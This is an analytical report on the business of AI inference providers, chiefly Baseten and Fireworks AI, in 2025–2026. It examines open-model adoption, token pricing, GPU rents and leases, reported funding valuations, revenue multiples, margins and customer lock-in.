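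Open models' six-month lag matters a lot to customers who need the best available model, but hardly at all to those whose work closed models could already do a year ago. Tasks such as summarizing meeting notes do not get harder each year, so open models can do more of them as they improve, even if the gap to the leading closed model never shrinks. This argument does not depend on open models having caught up, and it fits the evidence better than Blackbird's word does.

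Some demanding users also switched to open-weight models. David Heinemeier Hansson, the founder of the software company 37signals, made the open-weight Kimi K2 his everyday model for production work, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). Production code is a harder test of a model than a benchmark, though this is only one programmer's choice.

### Training on a company's own data

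A model that picks out billing codes from doctors' notes doesn't need most of a general model's abilities. A small model trained on enough examples of that one job may do it as well as a large one, at a fraction of the cost. For each token, a GPU has to read only about a ninth as much data to run a model with 8 billion weights as to run Llama 3 70B.

The examples often come from the product. When Fireworks announced its October round, it said that a user who corrects an answer or ignores a suggestion produces data that the next training run can use. A company that makes a coding assistant can apply reinforcement learning, with accepted edits as rewards and rejected ones as penalties. The developer of a general model never sees most of this data. Baseten called reinforcement learning "the latest catalyst" when it announced its January round.

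The computing for such training can be cheap. At Fireworks' current price of $14.58 per million training tokens for GLM 5.3, a run over 100 million tokens costs $1,458. The larger expense is paying staff to collect examples, write the tests used to reward outputs, and repeat the work when a better base model appears. Srivastava told TBPN that large enterprises were still 6 to 18 months away from adopting fine-tuned models, and that they were held back less by a lack of good models than by a lack of ability to operate them.

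To fill that gap, Baseten launched a training service in May 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *AI inference startup Baseten closes $150M investment backed by CapitalG* (2025) reports, and in December it announced the purchase of Parsed, a startup that specializes in reinforcement learning and post-training. According to Contrary Research, Baseten gives customers inference credits worth 20% of what they spend on training, presumably because it expects to earn more from running the finished model.

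It is hard to judge how much of the demand came from post-training, because nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell it. According to Verdict, Baseten said in mid-2026 that leading application companies put 30% to 50% of their model spending into customized and post-trained models. That range covers only leading companies, which are the most likely to have specialist staff. Contrary Research reports that Patreon, the membership platform, saves about $600,000 and 440 hours of engineers' time a year by using Baseten to run Whisper for automatic captions. Whisper is a small model that OpenAI had already trained specifically for transcription, so the case supports the use of specialized models but provides little evidence about training on a customer's own data.

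Some of this demand may also fade, because general models keep improving and a tuned model that beats them today may lose to the next release. Its owner then has to train again, which brings an inference company more business, or go back to renting a general model, which may mean switching to a closed-model developer.

### The price of one coding job

In a May 2026 comparison by Epoch AI, $300 a day bought about 5 million output tokens on Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, and about 25 million on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, or about $60 and $12 per million. These rates evidently include the input that goes with each output token, since providers charge much less than $12 per million for the output of such open models alone. At these rates, a coding job that produces 50,000 output tokens would cost roughly $3.00 on Opus 4.7 and $0.60 on Kimi K2.6.

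Prices for the best open models were in the same range at the end of 2026. If the job needs eight input tokens for each of its 50,000 output tokens, it has 400,000 input tokens. At Fireworks' list price for GLM 5.3, without caching, the input costs $0.56 and the output $0.22, for a total of $0.78.

Caching can change these totals as much as the choice of provider does. The 20-step bug fix above would cost $0.86 on GLM 5.3 if the server processed the full history at every step. If the server cached the history, only 48,000 of the 580,000 input tokens would be new, and the job would cost about $0.25. A model also loses half of its price advantage if it writes twice as many tokens to reach the same result.

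The fivefold difference is an 80% saving, at the top of the 60% to 80% range that Blackbird claims customers can cut from their OpenAI or Anthropic bills. Sacra gives a lower figure for Baseten's shared models, which it says typically cost over 50% less than comparable models. Srivastava told Contrary Research's source that the customers these savings attracted were companies "paying millions of dollars per quarter to OpenAI and Anthropic" and looking to spend less.

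Whether the open model is worth using depends on how much a mistake costs. On the job above, it saves $2.40. If an engineer whose time costs $100 an hour needs 15 minutes to find and fix a failed attempt, each failure costs $25. The saving then disappears if the open model fails on about ten more jobs per hundred than the closed one. For difficult programming, many companies would sensibly pay for the better model. The open model is more likely to save money in a product that labels millions of support tickets, where a single error costs little and nobody reviews each answer.

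Cheaper tokens also raise demand by making new uses worthwhile, but each token brings in less revenue. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history, according to an Epoch AI report summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By Baseten's own figures, its inference volume grew 100-fold in 2025 and its revenue about tenfold, so revenue per unit of volume fell by roughly 90%. A shift toward smaller models may account for part of the fall.

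### How much of the market moved

OpenRouter's public counts are the best data on the choice between open and closed models that don't come from the sellers. OpenRouter studied 100 trillion tokens and found that Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2% of the total in late 2024 to nearly 30% at their peak in 2025, as ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports. They averaged 13% for the year. Closed models kept about 70% of the total.

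The shift then accelerated. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) analyzed weekly data up to April 14, 2026, and found that total volume had risen 11.1-fold in a year. Chinese open-weight developers accounted for more than half of the tokens it tracked. Codesota counted only the nine largest vendors, so that share is not directly comparable with the one in OpenRouter's study.

These numbers cover a small and unusual part of the market. TBPN Digest puts OpenRouter's share of the world's language-model tokens at only 1% to 2% and notes that the service favors open models by design. Developers who want only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, while those who like to compare the latest open models have good reason to use OpenRouter. ARY News wrongly describes the percentages as shares of global usage.

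Token shares are also a poor measure of spending. Codesota warns that tokens from premium vendors cost 10 to 30 times as much. If open and closed models each handled half of the tokens, closed models would account for 91% of spending at a tenfold price difference and 97% at a thirtyfold one.

Surveys of large companies suggested the opposite of OpenRouter's charts. Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic, found in mid-2025 that open models handled 13% of companies' AI workloads, down from 19% six months earlier. Menlo had an interest in that result, as Baseten's backers did in the opposite one. But the finding fits Srivastava's own view that large enterprises had not yet adopted tuned open models. In another 2025 survey, cited by Contrary Research, 88% of organizations used AI somewhere in the business, but almost two-thirds had not begun to scale it across the company.

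Baseten could grow tenfold in 2025 while the great majority of corporate spending stayed with closed models, because it needed only about $180 million more in annualized revenue, which a few dozen heavy users could supply. AI-native startups, which build their whole product around models, moved to open models early because model bills are among their largest costs and they employ people who can evaluate models themselves. Most of the customers Baseten announced in this period were such companies, including Cursor, Notion, the medical note-taking service Abridge and the sales software maker Clay. Fireworks named bigger firms as well, including Samsung, Uber and DoorDash.

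### Demand against capacity

Epoch AI's measures of demand, such as the tokens Google processes and an estimate for all providers, were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026. It estimated that capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) gives a newer Epoch AI estimate for agents, which combines chip sales with measurements of how well each chip serves them. Capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from newer chips, which do more agent work per unit of raw computing power. Even the higher estimate is less than half the growth in demand.

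The two rates are hard to compare because the demand figures count all tokens alike, even though a token from a small model that summarizes search results needs much less computing than one from a trillion-parameter model. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It also found that the newest chips installed by the end of 2025 could have handled all the tokens then in use worldwide, at least with short and medium prompts. A shortage was most likely for long agent sessions, where the same chips produce far fewer tokens.

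Rental prices support the idea that chips had become scarce. The price of the one-year H100 contract that SemiAnalysis tracked rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, even though the chip was more than three years old and newer ones were on sale, which would normally have pushed its price down.

A GPU shortage can both help and hurt an inference company. An application maker that cannot get GPUs from its usual cloud may turn to a company that already has contracts with more than a dozen clouds. Software that doubles the number of tokens each chip produces is also worth more when more chips are hard to get. But Baseten and Fireworks rent GPUs in the same market, so rising rents increased their largest cost.

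### What investors expected

Investors in 2025 and early 2026 made two bets, the first being that AI use would keep growing. Garfinkle asked Jill Chase, a partner at CapitalG, what would happen if the AI boom ended. Chase replied that all AI products depend on inference, and that usage would grow massively even if it were "consolidated to three" companies. This is a plausible forecast for inference but a weaker case for Baseten, because three giant application companies would each have the money and engineers to run their own models. An independent inference company does best when there are many mid-sized customers, and Chase expected those too.

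The second bet was that customers would stay. Blackbird predicted that the choice of an inference provider would be "one of the stickiest decisions of the next decade", and Sarah Guo, the founder of Conviction and an early Baseten investor, told Garfinkle that the company had the stickiest customers in its field. The argument is that if a model slows down or stops, so does the product built on it. An application maker that has tuned its models with a provider's engineers, tested them under heavy traffic and reserved GPUs for a year therefore has little reason to risk switching for a slightly lower price. According to Contrary Research, Will Reed of Spark Capital observed that Baseten was winning a disproportionate share of customers without being the cheapest.

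How easily a customer can leave Baseten depends heavily on what they buy. Baseten's shared models accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's, as Sacra notes, so a developer can switch providers by changing the API address, key and model name. A tuned model on dedicated GPUs takes more work to move, though Baseten advertised in September 2025 that customers "aren't locked into proprietary black-box software". This freedom to leave helps Baseten win customers, but it weakens investors' case that the company will keep them.

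The customer lists are the best evidence against strong lock-in. Baseten, Fireworks and a third inference company, Together AI, all list Cursor as a customer, and both Baseten and Fireworks list Notion and the code-search company Sourcegraph. A customer with several suppliers can cut its spending with one of them without leaving, by sending most of its traffic to whichever is cheapest or fastest that week. Since most customers pay by use, counting how many stay would not reveal such a shift. Srivastava described application companies to Garfinkle as "very savvy, kind of no sunk cost", which suggests they switch readily.

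Investors had little chance to test the second bet in early 2026, because customers' total use was growing so fast that a provider could lose share and still grow. Sacra estimates that Baseten's annualized revenue tripled from $200 million in December to $600 million in March. The price investors paid in January was 25 times annualized revenue at the time, but just over 8 times the March figure.

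## May 2026: the reports of $11 billion and $15 billion

### Two reports on one day

On May 26, 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo and Katie Roof of The Information, a technology news site, reported that Baseten had been in talks to raise $1 billion at a valuation of $11 billion, including the new money. That was more than double its $5 billion valuation in January. They cited one person with knowledge of the fundraise.

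Bloomberg published *Fireworks AI In Talks for Funding at $15 Billion Valuation* at midnight UTC on May 27, 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of them said that Index Ventures, already a shareholder, would co-lead the round. Fireworks and Index declined to comment. Bloomberg cautioned that the funding was not complete and that the details could change.

Headlines in May reported the new valuations, but neither company closed a round that month. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, normally covers a startup's funding only once a valuation above $10 billion is confirmed, but its *New AI Infra Decacorns* (2026) led with both companies and acknowledged that the news was "a bit premature". On May 29, Renbarger and Weber described the two to a wider audience of investors as companies "reportedly entering the decacorn club".

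Reports of funding talks at this group of companies proved fairly accurate. The Information had reported in March that Together AI was seeking about $1 billion, and in July the company closed a round of $800 million at a valuation of more than $8 billion, according to The Next Web's *Together AI raises 800 million dollars in Series C*. The round was smaller than reported, but the valuation was close to the reported one. Baseten and Fireworks both closed rounds at higher valuations than reported, within two months of the reports.

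The person who described Baseten's talks also said that some investors had offered valuations of around $15 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Inference Firm Baseten Eyes Funding Round at $11 Billion Valuation*, a summary of The Information's article. People who know the terms of an unfinished round often work for the company or one of its investors, and reports of higher offers help the seller. The $15 billion figure is therefore weaker evidence than the $11 billion figure, although a company can have good reasons to turn down the highest bid, such as wanting a particular investor or a price that the next round can easily beat.

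### The price of a dollar of revenue

The same person put Baseten's annualized revenue at about $600 million, up from $200 million at the start of the quarter. Fireworks released its own figure on May 27, the day after news of the talks broke in the United States, when Qiao wrote on X that annualized revenue had passed $800 million. The reported valuations were about 18 times annualized revenue for Baseten and about 19 times for Fireworks.

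The two companies were now valued at nearly the same multiple of revenue. Baseten's multiple had fallen from about 25 in January because its sales had grown faster than its valuation. Fireworks' had risen from about 14 in October, when the company announced revenue of $280 million. Since then its revenue had grown about 2.9-fold and its valuation 3.75-fold, so investors were willing to pay about 1.3 times as much for each dollar of revenue.

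If Baseten had accepted an offer of $15 billion, its multiple would have stayed at 25.

### When Baseten reached $600 million

Renbarger and Weber wrote on May 29 that Baseten's revenue had jumped to $600 million from $200 million "at the start of the quarter". A reader in late May would take that to mean the beginning of April, but PYMNTS dates the $600 million to the end of the first quarter, in March. PYMNTS repeated this date in June in *Baseten Nears $1.5 Billion Funding Round as Inference Demand Surges*, and Sacra also gives March. March is almost certainly right, because PYMNTS was summarizing the original report and said the figure was the previous month's revenue times twelve.

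The $600 million figure was therefore about two months old when it was published. If Baseten had not grown in April and May, the multiple would still have been 18. Tripling in three months means growing by about 44% a month, and two more months at that pace would have brought annualized revenue to about $1.25 billion and the multiple down to about 9. Growth of 20% a month would have put the multiple near 13. The June coverage still used the March figure, so outsiders could not tell which multiple was right.

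Sacra and The Information both report that Baseten's revenue tripled in the quarter and grew twentyfold in a year, but Sacra probably took its numbers from The Information's article or from the same person. If so, the best-known figure about Baseten in the spring of 2026 comes from one anonymous source, who may have had an interest in the deal.

Annualized revenue of $600 million is also a poor guide to what Baseten had earned. If sales grew at a steady rate between the reported figures, the company took in about $180 million in the twelve months to March 2026, nearly $110 million of it in the last three. At a valuation of $11 billion, investors would be paying about 60 times that year's revenue.

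### A jump at Fireworks, or a bad estimate

Fireworks' revenue at the start of this growth is uncertain. Renbarger and Weber give $250 million for late October 2025, while the company announced more than $280 million that month. The lower figure may be a mix-up, because Fireworks also raised $250 million in October. Fortune's *Fireworks Raises $1.5B Series D, Reaches $1B ARR* (2026) describes revenue of more than $1 billion in July as up fivefold "year-over-year from its last funding round", which would put the earlier figure at about $200 million. But that round was only nine months old, and the increase from $280 million was about 3.6-fold.

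The estimates for the winter are harder to reconcile with Qiao's statement. Sacra's profile of Fireworks AI puts annualized revenue at about $305 million at the end of 2025. The website YesPress gives $315 million for February 2026, a number that appears to come from Sacra too. If these figures are right, Fireworks grew by about 3% a month from October to February and then by about 36% a month until late May. Monthly sales would have risen from $26 million in February to $67 million in late May.

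A jump like that is possible, since Baseten's revenue had just tripled in three months, and one or two large customers moving their traffic to Fireworks could account for much of an extra $40 million a month. But it is odd that Fireworks barely grew in the same weeks that a close rival, selling similar services to some of the same customers, grew faster than ever.

The February estimate may have been too low. Sacra's figures do not always match what companies report. Modal, a New York company that rents out computing power for AI programs, had revenue of $3.3 million in March 2025, or nearly $40 million a year, according to Palazzolo and Muppidi, also of The Information. In Modal (2026), its funding announcement of May 21, the company said its annualized revenue had passed $300 million and that it had grown fivefold since September, which implies annualized revenue of about $60 million that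 month. Yet Sacra's *Modal Labs* puts it at $90 million in June 2025. Either Modal's "fivefold" refers to something other than revenue, or Sacra's June estimate was much too high.

If Fireworks grew at an even pace between its own two statements, it grew about 16% a month and had reached roughly $510 million by the end of February. Its next statement fits this path better than it fits the February estimate, which requires growth of 36% a month. Going from $800 million in late May to $1 billion in mid-July takes about 14% a month. The comparison is rough because both figures are round numbers that the company said it had passed. Seven months of even growth would be better news for an investor than one extraordinary quarter, because it would be less likely to depend on a single customer or project.

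Fireworks' token volume is also easily large enough to support revenue of $1 billion a year. In July the company was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. At that volume, $1 billion a year is about 7 cents per million tokens, a twentieth of Fireworks' list price for GLM 5.3 input. Small models, cached input and discounts for large customers could bring the average down that far.

The published token counts don't show whether Fireworks was earning more per token or making up for lower prices with volume. Fortune reported that daily tokens had risen from 15 trillion to more than 40 trillion since the last funding round. If revenue started at $280 million, revenue per token would have risen by about a third. But Contrary Research's profile of Fireworks AI gives 10 trillion tokens a day for November 2025, and from that base revenue per token would have fallen by about a tenth.

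### One month times twelve

A run rate is firmer than some of the numbers that startups show investors. In *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR*, Palazzolo of The Information described companies that pitched revenue from signed contracts for products they had yet to deliver, or the total value of every deal that might close by the end of the year. Baseten's $600 million represents about $50 million of sales in one month, for models that customers had already run on its GPUs.

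Multiplying that month's sales by twelve assumes that the next eleven months will be like it, which usage-based billing does not guarantee. If Baseten's monthly sales start at $50 million and grow by 5% a month, it takes in about $840 million over the next year, and $11 billion is 13 times that. If sales shrink by 5% a month instead, it takes in about $440 million and the multiple is 25.

Like one-off jobs, the length of the month can distort annualized revenue. March is three days longer than February, so a company with steady daily traffic reports 11% more in March.

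Annualizing a single day's sales instead of a month's can change the figure even more. At 44% growth a month, Baseten's sales on the last day of March would have been well above the month's daily average, and multiplying them by 365 would have given about $720 million instead of $600 million. Renbarger and Weber do not say which period Qiao used for the $800 million, so part of the difference between the two companies' figures could come from the periods they annualized.

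Some investors had doubted usage revenue since well before May. In *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent*, Intel Capital, the chipmaker's venture arm, proposed calling much of it "Experimental Run-Rate Revenue". It argued that many customers try out AI for a few months, use a lot of it while they develop something, and then spend less or stop. Lily Lyman, a partner at Underscore VC, was milder in Fortune's *AI revenue comes in hot but can it stick* (2025). Lyman considered the revenue real and important but thought it was weaker evidence of lasting value than ARR once was, because subscription contracts with large companies had been so hard to win.

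Intel Capital's argument applies better to some of Baseten's sales than to others. A customer testing five models before it picks one will use less once it has decided. But when Notion's users ask for summaries, the requests continue as long as people use the feature, and Notion's only alternatives to Baseten are to use another provider or run the model itself. The reported $600 million does not separate experiments from live products, or customers with yearly commitments from those who can leave at any time. Investors in the talks could ask Baseten for that breakdown, so they may have had much better evidence for their price than was available to the public.

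The companies' size also counts in their favor. Palazzolo's examples of misleading growth were startups that went from nothing to $2 million within months, often because one or two big customers, such as consulting firms, were trying the product. To triple from $200 million, Baseten had to add about $33 million of sales every month. A trial rarely costs that much, although a few very large customers could still account for most of the increase.

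### The other rounds of that spring

Baseten and Fireworks were the most highly valued of several companies in inference and related businesses that raised money at about the same time. The table compares the four that had both a reported valuation and a revenue figure as of the end of May.

| Company | State of the round | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
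| Fireworks | In talks | $15 billion | Over $800 million (May) | About 19 |
| Baseten | In talks | $11 billion, with the new money | About $600 million (March) | About 18 |
| Modal | Closed | $4.65 billion, with the new money | Over $300 million (May) | About 15 |
| Together AI | In talks | $7.5 billion, or about $8.5 billion with the new money | About $1 billion (February) | About 8.5 |

On May 21, five days before the reports about Baseten and Fireworks, Modal announced its $355 million round, led by General Catalyst and Redpoint. According to PYMNTS, Modal had been aiming for a valuation of $2 billion and got more than twice that. Modal is only partly an inference business. More than a third of its revenue came from sandboxes, which are isolated environments where AI agents can safely run the code they write. Modal gained from agents because they increase demand for both sandboxes and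 tokens.

PYMNTS wrote in May that Together AI had already raised money at a $7.5 billion valuation, but Renbarger and Weber reported that it was still in talks. They were right, since the round did not close until July. The headline reproduced in Ben's Bites' *Together AI is in talks to raise ~$1B* also shows that the $7.5 billion did not include the new investment. Sacra's *Together AI* estimates that the company's annualized revenue reached $1 billion in February, up from about $618 million two months earlier.

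Together AI had more revenue than Baseten or Fireworks, but investors were prepared to pay less than half as much for each dollar of it. This is probably partly because Together AI also rents out whole clusters of GPUs, which leaves less room to earn money from software, and Sacra describes its token sales as high-volume and low-margin. Slower growth is probably another reason, since Together AI's revenue had slightly more than tripled since the middle of 2025, while Baseten's had grown twentyfold in a year. The timing also matters, because the $7.5 billion was already under discussion in March, before Modal's new price or Fireworks' $800 million was public.

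Fal, which serves models that generate images, video and sound, was reportedly raising $300 million to $350 million in March. OpenRouter, whose token counts have been used as evidence of the shift to open models, announced a $113 million round on May 28. The round valued it at about $1.3 billion, up from $547 million a year earlier, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenRouter raises $113M Series B led by CapitalG at $1.3B valuation* (2026), which cites The New York Times and PitchBook.

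OpenRouter (2026) announced that its weekly volume had risen from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens in six months. This is useful evidence about the whole group because it covers many providers and measures traffic directly, without annualizing. The fivefold rise makes it easier to believe that Baseten's revenue tripled in a quarter.

### Why so many rounds at once

Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, told Newcomer that "the revenue momentum for all of these companies is hard to deny". Das said many of them had multiplied their revenue in the first half of 2026 from a base of more than $100 million. The timing fits this explanation, since first-quarter results were available from April and investors who saw them would have had their offers ready by May.

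Das had a financial interest in these companies through Menlo, which had joined Modal's round the week before and already owned a stake in OpenRouter. In July, Menlo also invested in Fireworks. Other investors had stakes in several of these companies too. CapitalG had co-led Baseten's January round and now led OpenRouter's, Nvidia had invested in Baseten, Fireworks and OpenRouter, and General Catalyst backed both Modal and Together AI. An investor that sees one company's sales triple has good reason to look for others that serve the same demand. Once one of them raises money at a high valuation, the others can cite it in their own negotiations.

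Momentum matters so much because fast growth can make a high price look low within months, as it had for Baseten's January investors. At these prices, a good forecast of growth was far more useful than a precise figure for March. One sceptical investor complained to Newcomer that venture firms were applying a revenue multiple as if margins did not matter.

The gap between Together AI and the rest suggests that investors did not simply apply one multiple to every company. But they valued Baseten's and Fireworks' revenue almost identically, even though the two companies differ in whose software they use, how they began and, if the winter estimates are right, when their growth came. Investors seem to have been paying mainly for the growth of the market that both companies serve. A venture firm with stakes in several of these companies is therefore making a concentrated bet, because a slowdown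 in the use of open models would reduce the revenue of all of them at once.

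## The doubts of May 2026: margins, rented chips and dependence on a few customers

Renbarger and Weber headed their report on the two rounds "Margin Concerns Fade." Investors had worried less about costs once revenue took off, but the costs remained. Baseten and Fireworks rented all their chips, sold very similar services, and shared some customers, including one that was about to change owners.

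### What is left after paying for the GPUs

Sacra's profile of Fireworks AI puts the company's gross margin at about 50% and says it has told investors it is aiming for 60%. At 50%, annualized revenue of $800 million leaves $400 million of gross profit, from which Fireworks still has to pay its engineers and salespeople. A price of $15 billion was therefore 37.5 times annualized gross profit. A subscription software company with a 70% gross margin would have to sell for about 26 times its revenue to reach the same multiple.

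Reaching a 60% gross margin would lower the multiple only to about 31. Fireworks would have to cut its GPU costs from 50 cents to 40 cents per dollar of revenue, which means bringing in 25% more revenue for each dollar it spends on GPUs. Sacra expects the improvement to come from using GPUs closer to capacity, newer Nvidia chips, and a shift from shared servers toward dedicated GPUs, fine-tuning and long contracts.

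Growth lowers the multiple much more. If revenue doubles at the same margin, the multiple falls from 37.5 to less than 19. At Fireworks' pace between October and May, doubling takes between four and five months. This is the best defense of the investors whom a sceptic had accused of ignoring margins, but once growth slows, they are left with whatever margin the company has.

Baseten's gross margin is not public. Sacra calls it "strong" but gives no number. Based on the March revenue figure, the $11 billion valuation was about 46 times gross profit if the margin was 40%, 37 times at 50%, and 31 times at 60%.

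The price lists allow a rough check of Baseten's margin. Baseten currently lists an H100 at $6.50 an hour, and the market rent for one was $2.95 in late November. If Baseten sold every hour at the list price, it would keep 55% of the revenue after rent. With a 20% discount for a large customer, it would keep 43%. At the full list price but with an older lease at the March price of $2.35, it would keep 64%. A margin near Fireworks' is therefore plausible, though Baseten's actual mix of chips, leases and discounts could put it well above or below.

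Srivastava said in No Priors' *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on the AI Inference Crunch, Custom Models* (2026), a podcast interview from May 1, that Baseten ran its GPUs at "mid nineties utilization most of the time", a level he called uncomfortably high. If so, Baseten wasted little of the capacity it paid for, but could gain almost nothing more by filling idle chips. Further improvement in margins would have to come from faster software, cheaper leases or higher prices.

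Sarah Guo, a Baseten investor and one of the podcast's hosts, said in the same interview that the company expected more than $1 billion of revenue in 2026. At a 50% gross margin, the $11 billion valuation would be at most 22 times that year's gross profit, so an investor who believed the forecast could accept a mediocre margin.

### A worked example of leased capacity

An inference company must pay for the GPUs it has committed to whether or not customers send tokens, as Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026) points out. Suppose a company leases 1,000 GPUs around the clock at $3 an hour each, which comes to $26.3 million a year. If it takes in $52.6 million, or $6 per GPU hour, its gross margin is 50%. The table shows what happens to that margin if the company cannot cancel the lease.

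| Change | Revenue | Lease cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $52.6 million | $26.3 million | $26.3 million | 50% |
| Volume falls 20% | $42.0 million | $26.3 million | $15.8 million | 37.5% |
| Prices fall 30%, same volume | $36.8 million | $26.3 million | $10.5 million | About 29% |
| Both | $29.4 million | $26.3 million | $3.2 million | About 11% |
| Rent rises 94%, same revenue | $52.6 million | $51.0 million | $1.6 million | 3% |

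If the company loses 20% of its volume, its gross profit falls by 40%, because its costs stay the same. If it could hand back a fifth of its GPUs, the margin would return to 50%, so the length of a lease matters as well as its price.

An inference company can keep its revenue when prices fall if it sells enough extra tokens from each GPU. After a 30% price cut, it needs to sell about 43% more tokens from the same GPUs. Better serving software has raised output per GPU by more than that. But competitors make similar gains, which is one reason prices fall.

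Lease terms had become much stricter by May. According to Srivastava, a company that wanted about 1,000 B200s from a good cloud provider had to sign for three to five years and pay 20% to 30% of the total contract value in advance. In the example, a five-year lease costs $131 million, and a 20% prepayment equals a full year's rent. Customers who reserve capacity from Fireworks typically commit for one year, so an inference company with such a lease could owe rent for years after its customers' commitments end.

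Srivastava told No Priors that the business had "very interesting working capital requirements" and that he had learned a lot about debt recently. Asked whether the lease terms affected his thinking about going public, he said a company would do so sooner. A billion dollars of new equity looks less extravagant given that part of it goes to cloud providers as deposits.

### GPU rents in 2026

Chip rents rose in 2026, whereas the usual fears about long leases are that demand and prices will fall. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, and Srivastava said in May that it was still climbing, though the chip was about four years old. By late November the market rent was about a quarter above the March contract price, though the two are different kinds of price.

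The rental price of the newer B200 may have risen faster. In June, Srivastava said that cloud providers had told Baseten to expect an increase of about 94% when its B200 leases came up for renewal in October, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026). He added that anyone buying 1,000 GPUs would wait 12 to 15 months for delivery. He was speaking at an event held by Altimeter, which co-led Baseten's round that month, and Baseten, which sells GPU time, benefits when customers expect a shortage. The 94% was also the increase the providers had announced, and Baseten may have negotiated a lower one or moved to another cloud. As the last row of the table shows, renewing at a 94% increase without raising its own prices would consume nearly all of Baseten's gross profit on the chips.

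A long GPU lease gains value when rental prices rise. A company that leased 1,000 GPUs for three years at $3 an hour each saves $8.8 million a year if the market price rises to $4. If the price falls to $2, which could happen once newer chips arrive in large numbers, the company overpays by the same amount.

Estimates of how long a chip stays valuable vary widely. Srivastava suggested that an H100 might remain useful for nine years. Nexithon Technologies cites a conservative forecast by American Compute that a used H100 will sell for 11% to 19% of its original list price by 2027. A company in the middle of a five-year lease bears much of the same risk as an owner but cannot sell the chip.

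Renbarger and Weber raised the related worry that hyperscalers and AI labs do not have to lease computing power in the same way. When rents rise, a company that owns its chips can keep its prices where they are, and a renter can't match them for long. The owner gives up the higher rent it could have charged for those chips, but a large cloud company may accept that to win a customer.

Baseten responds by using many suppliers. Srivastava counted 18 clouds and 90 clusters of machines, and said Baseten could have a new provider running its software within half a day. Blackbird cited this as a main reason for investing, and expected the same software to move work onto AMD's chips or Google's TPUs. Srivastava was more cautious than his investor on both points. He thought there were probably a dozen good clouds, three or four of them in the top tier, and that an infrastructure company could move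 fastest with Nvidia. Having 18 suppliers protects Baseten if one of them fails or overcharges, but gives little protection against a shortage of Nvidia chips, which raises prices at all 18.

### How different the products are

Renbarger and Weber described the inference companies' offerings as fairly similar. Fireworks did more with APIs for custom models and Baseten more with deploying them, but both were adding services such as fine-tuning, and customers might keep switching to whichever was cheaper.

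Some services are easy to replace. In *Fireworks AI customer at Hebbia*, Asplund interviewed a former product manager at Hebbia, an AI software company that used Fireworks mainly to get recent open models quickly. Fireworks accepted requests in OpenAI's format, so Hebbia needed no special integration and could switch to another provider that used the same format with little work.

Srivastava conceded on the podcast that customers treat plain GPU rental as a commodity, saying "GPUs as a service is not sticky". But he claimed that customers do stay when inference comes with software. He said none of Baseten's 30 largest customers had ever left, and its net dollar retention was about 400% a year. This means that the customers it had a year earlier, including any who had since left, were together spending about four times as much.

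This retention figure is impressive, but it covers a short history. By Sacra's estimates, Baseten's annualized revenue went from about $30 million to $600 million in the year to March. If the customers behind the $30 million quadrupled their spending, they accounted for $120 million. The other $480 million, four-fifths of the total, would have come from customers in their first year with Baseten. This split is rough, because companies calculate retention in different ways and Srivastava gave the figure loosely. Still, most of the revenue had not yet been tested by a renewal or a price war.

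Tuned models, which carry most of both companies' traffic, are harder to move, as Nexithon Technologies argues. Another provider can load the weights, but the customer has to repeat the load tests and the security review, and rebuild any system that regularly retrains the model on data from the live product. Few companies would do all this to save 5%, though some would to save 30%.

### Free software and bundled services

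Even if customers find it hard to leave, a competitor with free software can force prices down. Sacra considers improvements in open serving engines the most structural long-term pressure on Fireworks. The data company Snowflake has released Arctic Inference, a free add-on for vLLM, and Nvidia offers businesses ready-packaged serving software called NIM. In Sacra's bad scenario, Fireworks' own software loses its lead and the company resells GPU time at a 50% margin, with no lasting advantage. That margin seems too optimistic, because if anyone with GPUs could offer the same speed, competitors would undercut it, and prices would probably fall by more than the 30% in the table.

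Baseten has less to lose here because it already builds on the open engines, but this also lets rivals copy more of what it does. Both companies also compete with Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, which design their own chips for fast inference and sell access to models running on them.

Sacra considers the hyperscalers a greater threat than any startup. Amazon's Bedrock service now lets a business import its own customized open model, including variants of Qwen, and run it through the same API as Bedrock's other models. The business already has a contract with Amazon, its security staff have approved Amazon as a supplier, and it may have committed to spending a fixed sum. If a bank has committed to $10 million a year with Amazon and is on course to use only $9 million, its next $1 million of inference on Bedrock is effectively free, so Fireworks could not win that work even by charging half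 as much.

Fireworks has responded by selling through the large cloud providers. It has a sales agreement with Amazon's cloud business and offers its service inside Microsoft's Foundry. These arrangements get it past customers' purchasing departments but leave it dependent on two competitors. Baseten sells through Benchling, which now offers models running on Baseten to the more than 1,300 biotech companies that use its software. Baseten also gives specialized model developers a way to sell their models. Belkhit, in *Baseten Builds a Distribution Channel for Specialized Model Labs*, judged Baseten's lead in this business meaningful but thought it would last only if Baseten grew fast enough and deepened its ties with the developers before competitors responded.

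Blackbird responds to the hyperscaler threat by arguing that each hyperscaler is tied to a leading AI lab, while Baseten can serve any model. That matters to an AI startup choosing the fastest tool for its product, but it may matter less to an insurer that wants one bill. Srivastava estimated that 99% of inference by volume came from companies selling AI applications rather than from enterprises building their own. Enterprises, the buyers most likely to prefer a hyperscaler, had hardly started buying, so the growth of early 2026 is weak evidence of how Baseten or Fireworks would do against Amazon.

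### Cursor and SpaceX

According to Renbarger and Weber, Fireworks in particular had depended on Cursor as a major customer, but they did not say how much of its revenue came from Cursor. Sacra estimates that Fireworks' 10,000 customers pay an average of about $28,000 a year, but warns that a small number of large deployments probably bring in most of the revenue.

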